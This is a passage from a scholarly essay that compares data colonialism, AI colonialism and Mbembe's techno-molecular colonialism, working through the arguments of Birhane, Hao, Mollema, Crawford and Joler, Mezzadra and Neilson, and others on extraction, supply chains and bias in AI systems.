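The breadth of "molecular" also creates a conceptual problem, because Mbembe's term seems to cover both extraction and contamination. A company that sequences a gene or records brain activity takes something it can use, while a mining company leaves dust in the lungs of people who live nearby. Extraction and contamination often come from the same operation, since a mine that ships metal abroad also pollutes the air around it. But proving that a company appropriated something takes different evidence from proving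 that it poisoned someone, and the label "molecular colonialism" conveys that power reaches into the body without distinguishing between the two.

### The second creation

The "techno" half of the term comes from the idea in the essay's title, "the second creation", which is Mbembe's name for the attempt to transfer the attributes of living beings to artificial things. The first creation is the biblical one, in which God shapes a body and breathes life into it. In the second, technology captures "the energy of the living" and builds it into partly organic, partly artificial components that act as human doubles. A clone of someone's voice that answers their calls would be a simple example.

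Mbembe splits the process into "decorporation, recorporation, and transcorporation" but doesn't define these terms. They seem to mean, roughly, taking life out of a body, putting it into another, and passing between bodies. He compares the process to Christian teaching about incarnation and resurrection, because people who move through screens can now appear in several places at once and can even seem to return from the dead. He calls the result a technological religion.

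He also calls it animism, the belief that objects have a spirit or life of their own. Europeans once cited animism as proof that Africans were backward, and Mbembe finds it ironic that the richest societies now surround themselves with objects that talk, respond and seem alive. But he distinguishes this new animism, which relies on artifice, from the African traditions he describes, which were based on vital force. In those traditions, a living body was open to air, water, fire, plants and animals, and it could last only if people left room for the cycles of life to renew themselves.

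The essay uses this contrast to connect digital devices to air pollution. If engineers can copy the attributes of life into devices, people can easily forget that living things need clean air and water. Mbembe doesn't explicitly make this a causal claim, and it would be hard to test as one. Coal plants polluted the air long before smartphones existed. It is better read as describing an attitude in which people value what they can extract from living things and neglect what keeps those things alive.

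### Capture, computation and brutalism

In the 2021 excerpt, Mbembe describes a new way of governing that he calls "government by capture, or by continuous annexation of life flows". He attributes it to "mutant powers", which he doesn't identify further. "Annexation" usually means taking territory, but he applies it to living processes. This annexation is also continuous, whereas conquest usually ends when a treaty or a border settles who owns the land. This kind of government can almost ignore history and speech because it doesn't need people to explain themselves. But according to Mbembe, it still meets resistance from physical reality, in flesh, blood, microbes and geological time.

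Computation makes continuous capture possible. In a passage that Mollema quotes from the English book, Mbembe gives the usual understanding of "the computational" as a technical system that captures, extracts and automatically processes data. He also thinks computation has changed production. He told Confavreux that material production is turning into digital production, and the economy into neurobiology. By the latter he seems to mean that businesses now earn money by anticipating and shaping people's desires. In the interview with Nilsen, he says that the mind and psychic life have become the main raw material of digital capitalism. Here he is very close to Couldry and Mejias, and he even says that colonisation is going on wherever people treat the world as "a vast field of data awaiting extraction".

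Brutalism is Mbembe's name for the wider form of power to which all this belongs. He borrowed it from the raw-concrete architectural style that became popular in the 1950s. Builders apply force to a material to give it a lasting shape, and Mbembe thinks governments and companies now treat human bodies the same way. He told Confavreux that brutalism is a programme of "reducing all that exists to the category of objects and matter" and making it calculable. He denied drawing a parallel with the historian George Mosse, who had described how the habits of the First World War brutalised European politics. Mbembe was interested in the speed and reach of present technology, which he considered new.

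In the same interview, Mbembe also applies the word to the draining of people's critical faculties and to an entire era. In the preface to *Brutalism*, which Frieda Ekotto quotes in *A Dream of Another World*, it describes "an age gripped by the planetary-scale pathos of demolition" and the waste that demolition leaves. The *Meditation* has a shorter version, "forced entry", which may be the most useful for understanding techno-molecular colonialism because it fits a drill in a mountain, a particle in a lung and a sensor that reads a nerve signal. In each case, someone breaks into a thing without its consent. A mountain cannot consent, so the comparison depends on Mbembe's view that the Earth is also a living body.

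### Why call it colonialism?

Mbembe's concept of colonialism is wider than foreign rule. He told Nilsen that colonial expansion since the fifteenth century had centered on the question of who owns the Earth. When European powers divided Africa in the nineteenth century, they answered that it belonged to them, and those with the most soldiers and the best technology made its resources private property. In the English book, *The Earthly Community* (2022), "colonial" also means a determination to separate people from one another and from other living things. He argues that nobody, not even a state, can really own the Earth, because its inhabitants depend on it and only pass through. On that view, a patent on a gene continues the colonial claim at a smaller scale, because someone again claims to own a part of life that others need.

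Mbembe also claims that extraction today descends directly from colonialism. His example is Cecil Rhodes, who took a huge share of South Africa's diamonds and gold in the nineteenth century and whose statue students forced the University of Cape Town to remove in 2015. Mbembe sees "an explicit kinship" between plantation slavery, the colonial plunder that Rhodes practised and extraction today. In all three, he argues, people deny that humans evolved together with the rest of nature, depend on it and owe it care. This shared attitude doesn't show that today's companies inherited their practices from men like Rhodes, although some mining companies did.

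Race is essential to Mbembe's argument because, he says, there is no colonialism without a large amount of structural racism. He expects data and calculation to produce future racial categories, so that racism moves "underneath and at the surface of the skin". He gives no example in the interview, but he might mean something like a border agency's risk score, which can sort travellers by origin without mentioning race.

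Mbembe's phrase "the becoming-black of the world" refers to an argument in his *Critique of Black Reason*, first published in French in 2013. He argued that slavery turned Africans into objects that owners could buy, use up and replace, and that similar treatment now threatens many more people. Olla explains in *Metamorphic Humanity* that this argument was new because other critics of neoliberalism had paid far less attention to what it borrowed from the racial methods of the past. In *Die terrestrische Gemeinschaft*, Mbembe writes that modern thought counted Black people as raw material that others extracted and burned for energy, an image that places slavery and coal in the same history. He also sees the old practice of sorting human beings returning, now where mathematics meets cells and neurons instead of with machines. That is the closest he comes in the preface to joining "techno" with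 "molecular".

In *The Pessimist's Optimist*, published in the London Review of Books, Kevin Okoth warns against reading "the becoming-black of the world" only as a threat. For Okoth, the phrase also raises the question of how Black people survived their dehumanisation and what others can learn from them. Mbembe gave Nilsen a much darker explanation, saying that technology threatens to turn everyone into artefacts and to make much of human muscle power unnecessary.

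The point about muscle power makes the word "colonialism" harder to justify. Rhodes needed Black miners, and the Spanish needed the labor draft at Potosí, but Mbembe thinks the present economy no longer needs everybody. His example is South Africa, where unemployment is very high although there is plenty of work to do. In the interview with Confavreux, he says the powerful are now less interested in seizing land than in building fortifications to keep out people who have nothing. If so, many of the victims are people whom nobody wants to rule or exploit. Their cells and neurons would be useful to the new order in principle, but it would often have no use for them as persons. Colonizers also expelled and killed people whose land they wanted, and Mbembe mentions the Americas, Australia and Namibia. The word can therefore still apply, but the closest precedent for this part of his account is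 the settler colony, which removed people, more than the mine or plantation.

### What reviewers object to

Coates finds a weakness in how Mbembe presents the African thought that he sets against brutalism. Mbembe's account of the Dogon, a people of Mali, relies on colonial-era ethnographers such as Marcel Griaule, whose work later scholars criticised heavily. He also treats the fiction of the Nigerian novelist Amos Tutuola as evidence of African myths in general. Coates asks what Mbembe can mean by the "ancient Dogon", especially since Mbembe has long attacked colonial writers for portraying African cultures as timeless. Mbembe again cites Griaule and his colleague Germaine Dieterlen in *On Diminishment, I* (Mbembe, 2025).

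Mbembe's Holberg lecture of June 2024 partly answers Coates's objection. He said that he had learned to see matter as animate while growing up in Cameroon, that this apprenticeship was short and never complete, and that it resurfaced in *La communauté terrestre*. So the books are not his only source. The objection still affects the second creation, which Mbembe judges by comparison with an "ancestral animism" that may owe something to French anthropologists. It affects his claims about dust, genes and data much less, because their truth doesn't depend on interviews with Dogon elders.

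Several reviewers criticize the writing in *Brutalism*. Okoth finds it so full of layered metaphors and references that it is hard to make out a coherent vision, and notes that it repeats passages from earlier books almost verbatim. Ekotto compares parts of it to scrolling through "some sort of academic darknet", though she also calls the book illuminating. Mbembe prefers evoking ideas to defining them, which leaves later authors free to fill in the meaning of techno-molecular colonialism, and readers can easily mistake their additions for his.

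Ekotto also regrets that Mbembe writes little in the book about African novelists and artists who already work on ecology and spirituality. Okoth objects on political grounds that Mbembe's remedies rely on the goodwill of the West, even though Mbembe knows Europe still takes raw materials from Africa.

Luca Bertocci, in *Achille Mbembe, Brutalism*, admires the hope for a shared planetary future in Mbembe's book but says that it at times presents existing technology as "alienation only", with no potential to lead to that future. The criticism also fits the *Meditation*, where almost every device threatens the body or the environment. Elsewhere Mbembe considers beneficial uses of technology. He asked Nilsen whether people could turn the instruments of calculation into instruments of liberation, and in *The Weight of Life* he wrote that African producers could use digital media to organise themselves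 and share what they create, at the expense of officials who live off them.

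## What does AI colonialism add to data colonialism?

In their account of data colonialism, Couldry and Mejias treat AI mostly as one more use for data that companies already take. Writers on AI colonialism pay more attention to what happens afterwards, when a lender, a hospital or a police force uses an AI system on people who had no say in its design. Some also study the mines and data-labelling offices that AI companies rely on. A writer can accept one of these additions without the other, so "AI colonialism" has a narrow meaning and a broad one.

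### Algorithms in Africa

Abeba Birhane argues that colonial governments ruled by force, whereas technology companies gain a similar hold over a society by controlling its digital infrastructure. She adds that the line between government and corporate power is blurred, because companies and governments depend on each other. The fullest version of her argument is *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), which followed an online magazine article, *The Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2019), and a talk at a machine-learning conference, *Algorithmic Colonization* (2019).

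One of Birhane's examples is Facebook's 2016 announcement that it was making a population density map of most of Africa from satellite images and population data. She objects that the company gave itself the authority to say where Africans live, and justified this with talk of "connecting the unconnected". Facebook later gave maps of this kind to aid organisations for free, and they are useful for planning vaccination campaigns. That weakens the charge that the company took something, since nobody in a photographed village had less afterwards. But a foreign company was still deciding what counted as knowledge about the continent, which was her other complaint.

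She also worries that tools that work in rich countries may fail elsewhere, and compares them with breast cancer screening. According to a study she cites, mammograms do little to reduce deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients tend to be younger, come to hospital later and have fewer treatments available. Examination by hand works better for them. An imported diagnostic algorithm could fail for similar reasons.

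Imports can also crowd out local products. Birhane cites a figure that 90 per cent of Nigeria's software comes from abroad. This is weaker evidence of colonialism than it seems, because most European countries also rely on American software and few people would call them colonies. Nigeria's government probably has less power than theirs to make a foreign company change its product, but the import figure doesn't measure that.

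Part of Birhane's argument is close to data colonialism. Lenders in Africa judge borrowers by their browsing history, likes and locations, and she compares talk of a "data rich continent" to the coloniser's habit of treating people as raw material. Couldry and Mejias had already described companies that profile people and treat them according to the profile. Birhane adds a concern about whose values engineers build into a system before they export it. She doesn't oppose AI itself, and she praises a Kenyan researcher's model that detects disease in cassava plants early.

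### Algorithmic coloniality

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) set out a more systematic version in *Decolonial AI*. They use the term "algorithmic coloniality" and intend it "to build upon data colonialism". Because they speak of coloniality, they only have to show that an inequality continues a pattern that colonial rule established. They divide the harms into algorithmic oppression, exploitation and dispossession.

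Algorithmic oppression occurs when automated decisions keep one group below another. Mohamed and colleagues discuss a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of need, and as a result it passed over Black patients more often than white ones. The fault was in choosing to predict cost. Paying the patients for their records would not have corrected it, so an account of data extraction alone would miss the problem.

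Algorithmic exploitation includes low-paid data labelling and the testing of unfinished systems on people with little legal protection. In one of their cases, the British consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. If they mean the American election and the Brexit referendum, both held in 2016, only the Nigerian test came first. Their example from New Zealand suits the word "colonial" better because, by their account, the government there first aimed its predictive system for child welfare at Māori, who are a colonised people in the ordinary sense.

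Mohamed and colleagues use the term "algorithmic dispossession" for the way rules and policies concentrate power in a few hands. In 2019 India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a G20 declaration on data flows, because they did not think it represented their concerns. Mohamed and colleagues take this as evidence of how little influence poorer countries have. But these countries were able to refuse, which a colony could not have done. Mohamed and colleagues warn that dividing the world into centres of power and peripheries can oversimplify, and it seems to do so here.

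### From data to the supply chain

Mohamed and colleagues list five "sites of coloniality", none of which is a mine or a power station. The idea that AI colonialism covers everything needed to make AI came mainly from journalism and political economy.

Karen Hao's series on AI colonialism appeared in MIT Technology Review in April 2022. Her introduction, *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*, credits *The Costs of Connection* as a founding text. She reports from South Africa on surveillance that reinforces racial divisions, and from Venezuela on labelling firms that found cheap workers during an economic collapse. The other two parts cover resistance by ride-hailing drivers in Indonesia and by an Indigenous couple in New Zealand who are trying to keep control of their community's language data. Hao cautions that the AI industry does not seek to capture land as the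 conquistadors did, and that accusing it of repeating colonial violence would diminish past traumas.

Four years later, after writing *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI and the wider industry, Hao made a stronger claim. In *Data Rich* (Hao, 2026), an interview that the AI Now Institute published before a summit in India, she says that Silicon Valley is dispossessing most of the world of "their resources, their land, their labor, their data". She had left out land in 2022.

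The interview is about calling poor countries "data rich". Birhane had objected that such talk ignores the person behind each data point. Hao thinks it encourages governments to make a bad deal. They want a say in decisions that others are making about the future of AI, but they have little capital, partly because of colonialism. So they offer their people, minerals and data, and most of the gain goes to countries that are already rich. She sympathises with these governments, but thinks their choice repeats history.

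She also compares AI companies to empires in how they justify themselves. The companies influence which research comes out about AI's abilities and limits, and they present themselves as a "good empire" that must control the technology before a "bad actor" gets it. This fits the ideological component of colonialism in Couldry and Mejias's list. The comparison is weaker where it covers fear of AI in general, because many people who fear AI want companies to slow down rather than expand.

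Hao would rather see countries build small, specialised systems with the people who will use them. Her example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station that developed speech recognition to transcribe its archive. A small system is enough for that, but general-purpose models now do a great deal of work, in software and science for example, that no small system can do. Hao doesn't explain how a country that rejects these models would make up for the loss.

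Muldoon and Wu had given the broad view a theoretical form in 2023. They focus on two of Quijano's four areas of colonial control, the economy and knowledge, and trace both through what they call the colonial supply chain of AI. They start with the metals in the hardware, rather than with data collection as most earlier studies of AI production did, and follow the chain through electricity and water use to data work and electronic waste. They also count the belief that AI is neutral and universal as a product of the industry, which lets them treat mining and Western ideas about knowledge as parts of the same system.

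This brings back the old divisions between North and South, which no longer matter in the same way in Couldry and Mejias's theory. Muldoon and Wu describe a chain in which poorer countries supply ore and cheap labour and Western companies take most of the profit. China fits this description badly, because they present it largely as a place where people mine minerals under bad conditions, but Chinese companies also build some of the leading AI models.

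Two related terms overlap with AI colonialism but do not require AI. The researcher Michael Kwet uses "digital colonialism" for domination through software, hardware and network connectivity, mainly by American companies. One of his concerns is that pupils in South African schools can become dependent on the products of a few foreign firms. His argument would apply even to a classroom that used only ordinary Microsoft programs. Madianou's "technocolonialism" concerns humanitarian aid, and would apply to a refugee camp that registers people by fingerprint.

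### Overlap without equivalence

Mollema explains most explicitly how the two concepts differ. He says AI colonialism "conceptually overlaps" with data colonialism because the extraction of data serves AI. But he calls them "inequivalent", since the term "AI colonialism" is meant to draw attention to the injustices that people commit, worsen or prolong when they develop and use AI systems.

His explanation of the overlap is slightly off, because if all data extraction served AI, data colonialism would be part of AI colonialism. The two concepts do overlap, but each also covers cases that the other does not. A broker can sell a list of addresses without using any AI, and a police force can misuse a facial recognition system even if its makers had permission for every photograph.

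Mollema gives three reasons for calling AI colonial, and he treats them as reasons to decolonise it. His political reason is that AI strengthens the hold of digital capitalism. Language models and faster chips let companies profit more quickly from anything they can turn into data, and he expects this to push poorer people and countries further to the margins. His political reason also concerns state power. Couldry and Mejias concede that data colonialism relies less on physical violence than the old colonialism did, and some critics see this as a break between the two. Mollema finds that idea "laughable" because governments can use AI to locate, classify and imprison people.

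One of his examples shows how hard it is to say when such uses are colonial. He blames SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, for the unfair debts and child removals that minority families suffered in the childcare benefits scandal, but the tax authority used a different risk model in that case. Many of the families had Turkish or Moroccan roots, and the Netherlands never ruled either country. If the case is colonial, it must be because officials ranked people in a way that descends from European colonialism in general.

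The ecological reason concerns electricity, mining and toxic waste. Mollema argues that southern countries bear the damage while northern ones get most of the benefit, which continues the old division between countries that supply raw materials and countries that consume the products. He also objects to the claim that AI will solve climate change, because he thinks it makes people less willing to act, but he offers no evidence for this. Hao, who is just as critical of the industry, recommends specialised AI for running electricity grids and saving energy in buildings, so the hope that AI can help with climate change is not only an excuse for inaction.

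The epistemic reason is that AI systems present Western knowledge and values as universal. Models learn from records of the past, and Mollema argues that they therefore carry old injustices into the future while seeming to state facts. He goes too far when he says that AI "cannot but reproduce" racist and sexist content. Developers can train a model to avoid slurs, and today's chatbots seldom produce them unprompted. It is harder to remove assumptions that nobody notices, such as the assumption that some wedding clothes are normal and others are costumes.

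This reason does not depend on extraction. Suppose a company paid for every text and image in its training data, ran its data centres on solar power and gave its labellers good salaries. The ecological reason would lose most of its force, and so would the part of the political reason about exploitation. But the company's model might still describe a Māori ceremony the way a Victorian traveller would have, because many of the books it learned from were written from that point of view, whether or not the company paid for them.

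### Captions for human zoos

The clearest test of the epistemic claim uses photographs of "human zoos", exhibitions that displayed colonised people in Europe and the United States, mostly between the 1870s and the 1930s. In *‘We can see a savage’*, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025) had Midjourney, a system best known for generating images, write captions for 100 of these photographs. James Muldoon, who had developed the idea of the colonial supply chain with Wu, was on the team.

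Alenichev and colleagues chose photographs that were already common online, so that Midjourney's training data would probably include them or near copies. They first generated 20 captions for each photograph and sorted the words and phrases under five kinds of harm drawn from postcolonial theory and histories of the exhibitions. They then generated more captions until no new themes appeared, for a total of over 3,800. A caption could count under several kinds of harm.

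| Harm | What the team counted | Share of captions |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | ignoring or mislabelling a people's customs and identity | 54.5% |
| Essentialism | reducing people to a simple type, for example "tribal" | 41.6% |
| Othering | presenting people as exotic, mysterious or strange | 28.4% |
| Infantilisation | describing adults as childlike or in need of care | 26.8% |
| Dehumanisation | describing people as animals or objects | 11.1% |

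The team found strong parallels between these captions and the way the organisers had originally presented the exhibitions. Alenichev and colleagues point out on the project's website that the training material included modern criticism of colonialism as well as colonial archives, but that this did not prevent the parallels.

The figure of 54.5 per cent for cultural erasure is hard to interpret, because the team's definition would include "two women walking" if the women were in fact performing a ceremony. The figure therefore combines contempt with ignorance, and a person who knew nothing about the photograph might make the same mistake. The sample also consists entirely of photographs of human zoos, so it can't show how often Midjourney would misdescribe Europeans in photographs of the same age. And Midjourney's captioning tool mainly suggests prompts for making similar pictures, which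 probably encourages dramatic wording. But none of this explains away the dehumanising captions, about one in nine, which described people as animals or things.

*Visual Orientalism in the AI Era* (2025) puts the dividing line in a different place. It applies to AI-generated images Edward Said's argument that Western writers portrayed the East as exotic and passive to define themselves against it. The study analysed 396 pictures, one for each combination of 12 countries, 11 concepts and three image generators. One picture per combination is thin evidence about any one country, because the same prompt produces a different picture each time. Overall, the study finds that the old contrast between West and East has narrowed into a bias towards the English-speaking world.

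If that is right, a former colonial power could be at a disadvantage because its people write in a language other than English. Part of what looks colonial in these systems may then come from the amount of English in the training data. But English owes much of its reach to the British Empire, so this explanation doesn't rule out a colonial one.

### Narrow and broad uses

In the narrow sense, AI colonialism means harms caused by AI systems themselves, such as a foreign model overriding local judgement or misrepresenting a culture. *Decoloniality impact assessment for AI* similarly describes "algorithmic colonialism" as the use of AI in relationships that resemble the coercion or paternalism of colonial rule. Its example is content moderation and humanitarian work in Africa, where foreign assumptions about security and morality can displace local approaches to justice.

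Much of the work from 2026 also describes what AI systems produce in colonial terms. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that colonial governments ruled partly through language, and argues that speech recognition can extend that rule when it favours colonial languages over indigenous ones. *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) finds a "colonial impulse" in AI systems whose images and stories are recognisably Hindu but detached from scripture and region. It warns that seeing enough of this material may change how Hindus understand their own traditions, as happened when missionaries and officials in colonial India influenced which texts became prominent.

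*Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of online platforms that prioritise colonial content, defines colonialism as the domination of another land and its peoples through settlement, military strength and economic control. By that definition, a platform can spread colonial ideas without colonising anyone, so "coloniality" would be a more accurate word than "colonialism" for most of the narrow cases, including the human-zoo captions.

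In its broad sense, AI colonialism covers the whole supply chain. Muldoon and Wu use the term this way, as does Hao, who lists minerals and labour alongside data. Mollema uses both the broad and narrow senses in one paper. His introduction uses AI colonialism as an umbrella term for mining, data and Mbembe's term. When he later distinguishes it from data colonialism, he appeals to the injustices of AI systems, which is closer to the narrow sense. His argument about biased models does not by itself justify including mining.

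In *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, Couldry and Mejias (2026) still approach AI through data extraction and corporate power. Politicians mix the different meanings. IANS's *UN hears warning of 'colonisation by data'* (2026) reports that Philip Davis, the prime minister of the Bahamas, told the General Assembly in September that data had become the newest raw material. He added that platforms could take information from developing societies and return versions of their identities shaped by others. Davis was making both the extraction argument and the epistemic one.

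These two complaints are worth separating because solving one can make the other worse. If a foreign company's speech recogniser works badly in Yoruba, the obvious remedy is to collect many more hours of Yoruba speech. That would improve the system for Yoruba speakers, but the company would own more of their data. Te Hiku Media avoided this by building its own recogniser and refusing to hand the recordings to large technology companies. It could do so because its archive held decades of broadcasts, which few other language communities have.

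## How are data and natural resources joined into one colonial structure?

Mollema makes the most direct attempt to treat the extraction of data and of natural resources as one colonial phenomenon. He does this on the second page of his paper, while introducing his terms, and defends it briefly some pages later. He doesn't set the argument out step by step, but it seems to run like this:

1. AI depends on data, minerals, energy and labour.
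2. As companies build and use more AI, they need more of each.
3. Mbembe's "techno-molecular colonialism" names a colonialism that treats everything, from neurons to ecosystems, as raw material.
4. The taking of data, the taking of natural resources and the colonialism that Mbembe describes share colonial characteristics.
5. They therefore belong under one term, "AI colonialism".

Few people would dispute that AI depends on all four inputs. The claim that its demand for them is growing holds for computing power and electricity, but is weaker for some minerals. Mollema's list of minerals includes lithium, but according to figures collected in Crawford and Joler's *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), a smartphone battery usually contains less than eight grams of it, while a Tesla's battery pack contains about seven kilograms. Electric cars are therefore a more likely reason than AI for the growth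 in lithium mining. The claim is stronger for copper. Böhlen and Krishna's *Scrapyard AI* (2026) points out that data centres need copper for power and cooling, and that competition for it is one reason mining companies are merging.

The argument depends mostly on the shared colonial characteristics, which Mollema explains the least. He quotes Butt's three features of colonialism and the four components that Couldry and Mejias list, but he doesn't apply either list to a mine and then to a dataset. Cultural imposition, for instance, fits a language model much better than it fits a lithium mine. The two kinds of extraction may each have some colonial features without having the same ones.

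The conclusion can also mean more than one thing. Mollema says that he groups these things under "AI colonialism" "for the purposes of this paper", which sounds like a choice of vocabulary. Such a definition can't be false, but it doesn't explain how the world works. Elsewhere he goes further, saying that the colonial label leads to a better understanding of AI's injustices. He also counts colonialism as part of global capitalism, which he calls a "hyperobject", the philosopher Timothy Morton's word for things spread very widely over time and space. For the label to explain anything, the things under it must be connected in some way that matters, so Mollema needs the single-structure claim as well as the definition.

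### What Mollema adds to Mbembe

Mollema describes techno-molecular colonialism as a fusion of colonialism's tendencies to exploit and extract with "capitalization", which extends to the "molecular" depths of human behaviour and the Earth's ecologies. Mollema adds capital, extraction, human behaviour and AI to a 2020 sentence by Mbembe.

Mollema also changes how the parts relate. Mbembe places the transformation of environments beside the new colonialism, joined by "and", whereas Mollema makes ecologies one of the things the new colonialism extends into. This small change lets one term cover both a dataset and a mine, so Mollema's gloss already contains part of the conclusion.

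Some of these additions may come from Mbembe's 2022 English book, which Mollema cites for the term, and Mbembe's remark about "atoms, cells and neurons" is consistent with them. There is also a good reason to describe ecological damage as colonial. Yılmaz (2025), in *Digital Colonialism, Ecological Crisis and the Limits of Techno-Primitivism*, objects that the word "Anthropocene" blames humanity as a whole for damage that came mostly from industrialised countries and their colonial economies. A reader who knew only that Mbembe links the viral age to the Anthropocene might make the same mistake, which the word "colonialism" corrects.

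But Mollema weakens his case by adding that the market behind the new colonialism treats everything as raw material "ready for datafication". Copper doesn't fit this description, because a mining company may collect a lot of data about a deposit, but it does so to get the metal. The dust and toxic gases in Mbembe's essay fit even less well, because they involve contamination rather than extraction. Mollema returns to the right to breathe near the end of his paper, where he discusses repairing the damage that AI does to ecosystems, but he doesn't include it in his definition of the term.

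An older idea of Mbembe's would have supported his argument better. Mezzadra and Neilson (2017), in *On the multiple frontiers of extraction*, quote a passage from the French original of *Critique of Black Reason* in which the slave trade turns Africans into "living minerals from which metal is extracted", and then turns the metal into money. The passage joins people and minerals within a single trade that historians can document, without relying on a resemblance between two industries centuries apart.

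Mollema's wording is closer to that of Crawford and Joler, whose essay he cites, than to Mbembe's sentence. They end the essay by describing a new extractivism that reaches "the furthest corners of the biosphere" and the deepest layers of human thought and feeling.

### The supply chain of a smart speaker

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and Vladan Joler, an academic who maps hidden technical systems, began with a product, the Amazon Echo voice-controlled speaker, rather than a concept. They open with a scene from an Amazon advertisement in which a woman carrying a sleeping child asks the device to turn on the hall lights. They then map what has to happen for the lights to come on.

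The map combines the extraction of material resources, human labour and data, and follows all three from the making of the device to its disposal. From left to right, it runs from ore in the ground to electronic waste, and from top to bottom, it runs from the person speaking to the store of human knowledge that Amazon uses to train its system. The woman in the hall is a customer, but her recorded voice is also a resource, and she does a little unpaid work for Amazon when she rephrases a question that the device misunderstood.

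Crawford and Joler connect the stages with a triangle adapted from Marx, in which workers use tools and materials to make a product that becomes the material for the next stage. The miner's ore goes to the smelter, the metal goes to the component factory, and so on up to Amazon and its founder, Jeff Bezos. They contrast cobalt miners in the Congo, whom Amnesty International found earning about a dollar a day, with Bezos, who made an average of $275 million a day in the first five months of 2018. A miner would need more than 700,000 years to earn that much.

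Crawford and Joler show that Bezos and the miner belong to the same network of production, but not that he is rich because the miner is poor. The figure for Bezos comes from an index that tracks billionaires' wealth, and most of his came from the rising price of Amazon shares. The essay doesn't connect any particular part of that rise to cobalt, or even to the Echo.

Their own research also makes it hard to picture anyone ruling this network. The chipmaker Intel needed more than four years to be sure that its microprocessors contained no tantalum from the Congo, because it had over 19,000 direct suppliers in more than 100 countries. At Potosí, by contrast, the Spanish viceroy set the number of men each village had to send. A supply chain that the buyer can barely trace may still harm people badly, but it isn't much like a colonial administration.

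Crawford extended the approach to the whole industry in her book *Atlas of AI* (2021), with chapters on earth, labour, data, classification and the state. Turning Point's review, *Mapping the Planetary Costs of AI*, describes how she visits Silver Peak, a lithium mine in Nevada, and traces the growth of San Francisco to mining and the seizure of land. These examples show that the harm from mining for AI does not fall only on poor countries, although settlers had taken both places from indigenous peoples. The reviewer writes that Crawford seems reluctant to use the parallel with colonialism, but argues that her material supports it. Mollema, summarising the Echo map, writes that the speaker's sleek design hides "an intricate colonial system", whereas Crawford and Joler themselves write mostly about exploitation and extractivism.

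Crawford and Joler's one undeniably colonial case is the nineteenth-century telegraph. Engineers insulated undersea cables with gutta-percha, a latex from trees that grew mainly in the Malay region. Malay, Chinese and Dayak workers felled the trees, which was dangerous and poorly paid, and merchants sold the latex through British-ruled Singapore to manufacturers in Britain. By the early 1880s, felling had stripped the jungles of Malaya and Singapore of the tree.

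Crawford and Joler's figures for the latex are unreliable. They say that a tree yielded about 300 grams and that a ton took 900,000 trees, but at 300 grams each, 900,000 trees would yield about 270 tons, roughly what they say the first transatlantic cable needed. They also say the tree is extinct, but it isn't, and the Dutch later grew it on plantations in Java. Still, they are right on the main point, that a colonial power used up a natural resource to build a communications network and ruled the port through which the resource passed.

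### A wider idea of extraction

Mezzadra, a political theorist, and Neilson, who studies culture and labour, use the idea of extraction to connect mines to data. They apply the term both to literal extraction from the earth and to cases in which companies profit from human cooperation they did not organise. A factory owner hires workers and directs what they do, whereas a social media company makes money from friendships that mostly existed already. Ore is similar in that no mining company made it. Mezzadra and Neilson say that in such cases capital depends on its "outsides", meaning whatever it uses but did not produce.

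This idea grew out of a debate in Latin America about "neo-extractivism". Critics applied the word to governments, including left-wing ones, that funded social programmes by exporting minerals, oil and soy, much of it to Asia. In *A Critique of the Extractive Operations of Capital*, Gago and Mezzadra (2018) extended the concept beyond mining and large-scale farming. In related work, they applied it to financial companies that profit from the informal economies on the edges of cities such as Buenos Aires. Mezzadra and Neilson add Uber, property speculation, genetic research and large retailers that push costs back onto their suppliers.

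The wider idea also supports Couldry and Mejias's reply that natural resources, like data, must be prepared before anyone can exploit them. Mezzadra and Neilson cite the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who points out that coal must be transported, stored, sorted and graded before anyone can sell it as a commodity.

Mezzadra and Neilson are much more cautious than Mollema about joining data and natural resources into one structure. They say that literal extraction supplies the energy and matter that "fuel the whole machine", which is close to Mollema's first premise. But they decline to call extraction the dominant form of capitalism, and they stress that mining, soy farming, logistics and finance relate to their outsides in very different ways. Their later book, *The Politics of Operations*, treats mineral extraction and data mining as separate case studies, alongside ports and finance. They object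 to the word "extractivism" because most people associate it only with mines and plantations, although Crawford and Joler credit them with using it to name what connects these activities.

The wider idea of extraction covers mortgages, taxi apps and gold mines alike. Calling data collection extractive in this sense therefore explains little about what it shares with gold mining in particular, and by itself explains nothing about colonialism.

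### Three meanings of "one structure"

The claim that data and minerals belong to one structure can mean that they are parts of one supply chain, that companies take them according to the same pattern, or that both takings belong to one continuous history. Mollema relies on all three meanings. He says that digital capitalism depends on material ecosystems, that its forms of extraction share colonial characteristics, and that colonialism has not stopped since the sixteenth century. Yılmaz combines the second and third when he writes that the extraction behind digital infrastructure serves to "mirror and intensify" colonial logics, which implies both resemblance and continuation. Each meaning needs different evidence, so a writer who moves between them can easily defend one and conclude another.

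If the structure is a supply chain, the ore, electricity, labour and data must all feed the same products. Crawford and Joler come close to showing this for the Amazon Echo, but their lithium example doesn't fit, because the speaker plugs into the wall and needs a battery only for a mobile base. Even a long supply chain isn't necessarily colonial. In his essay *I, Pencil* (1958), the American writer Leonard Read traced a pencil's graphite to Ceylon, a British colony until 1948, and used the story to praise free markets. Crawford and Joler draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of story. Deciding between them requires knowing who along the chain could have refused and how the gains were divided.

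If the structure is a pattern, the cases do not have to be connected. A company in Toronto and a company in California could treat people in the same colonial way without ever dealing with each other. This meaning needs a precise description of the pattern, fixed in advance, that fits the colonial cases and leaves out ordinary business. Mezzadra and Neilson's account of the Porgera gold mine in Papua New Guinea suggests one. The Ipili, an indigenous people, own the surface of the land, but the national government owns the minerals beneath and may lease them to outsiders whether or not the Ipili agree. Terms of service are comparable when they leave a user in charge of her life but give a company the record of it. In both cases a legal rule separates the commercially valuable part from the part that people keep, and people have little power to refuse.

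I find this the most promising version of the pattern because it is more exact than "taking without consent". It still leaves out much of what happened at Porgera, where the mine damaged the environment, people had more trouble feeding themselves and trespassers were shot. It would also include the many countries where the state owns the oil under private land, though nobody calls them colonial for that reason alone.

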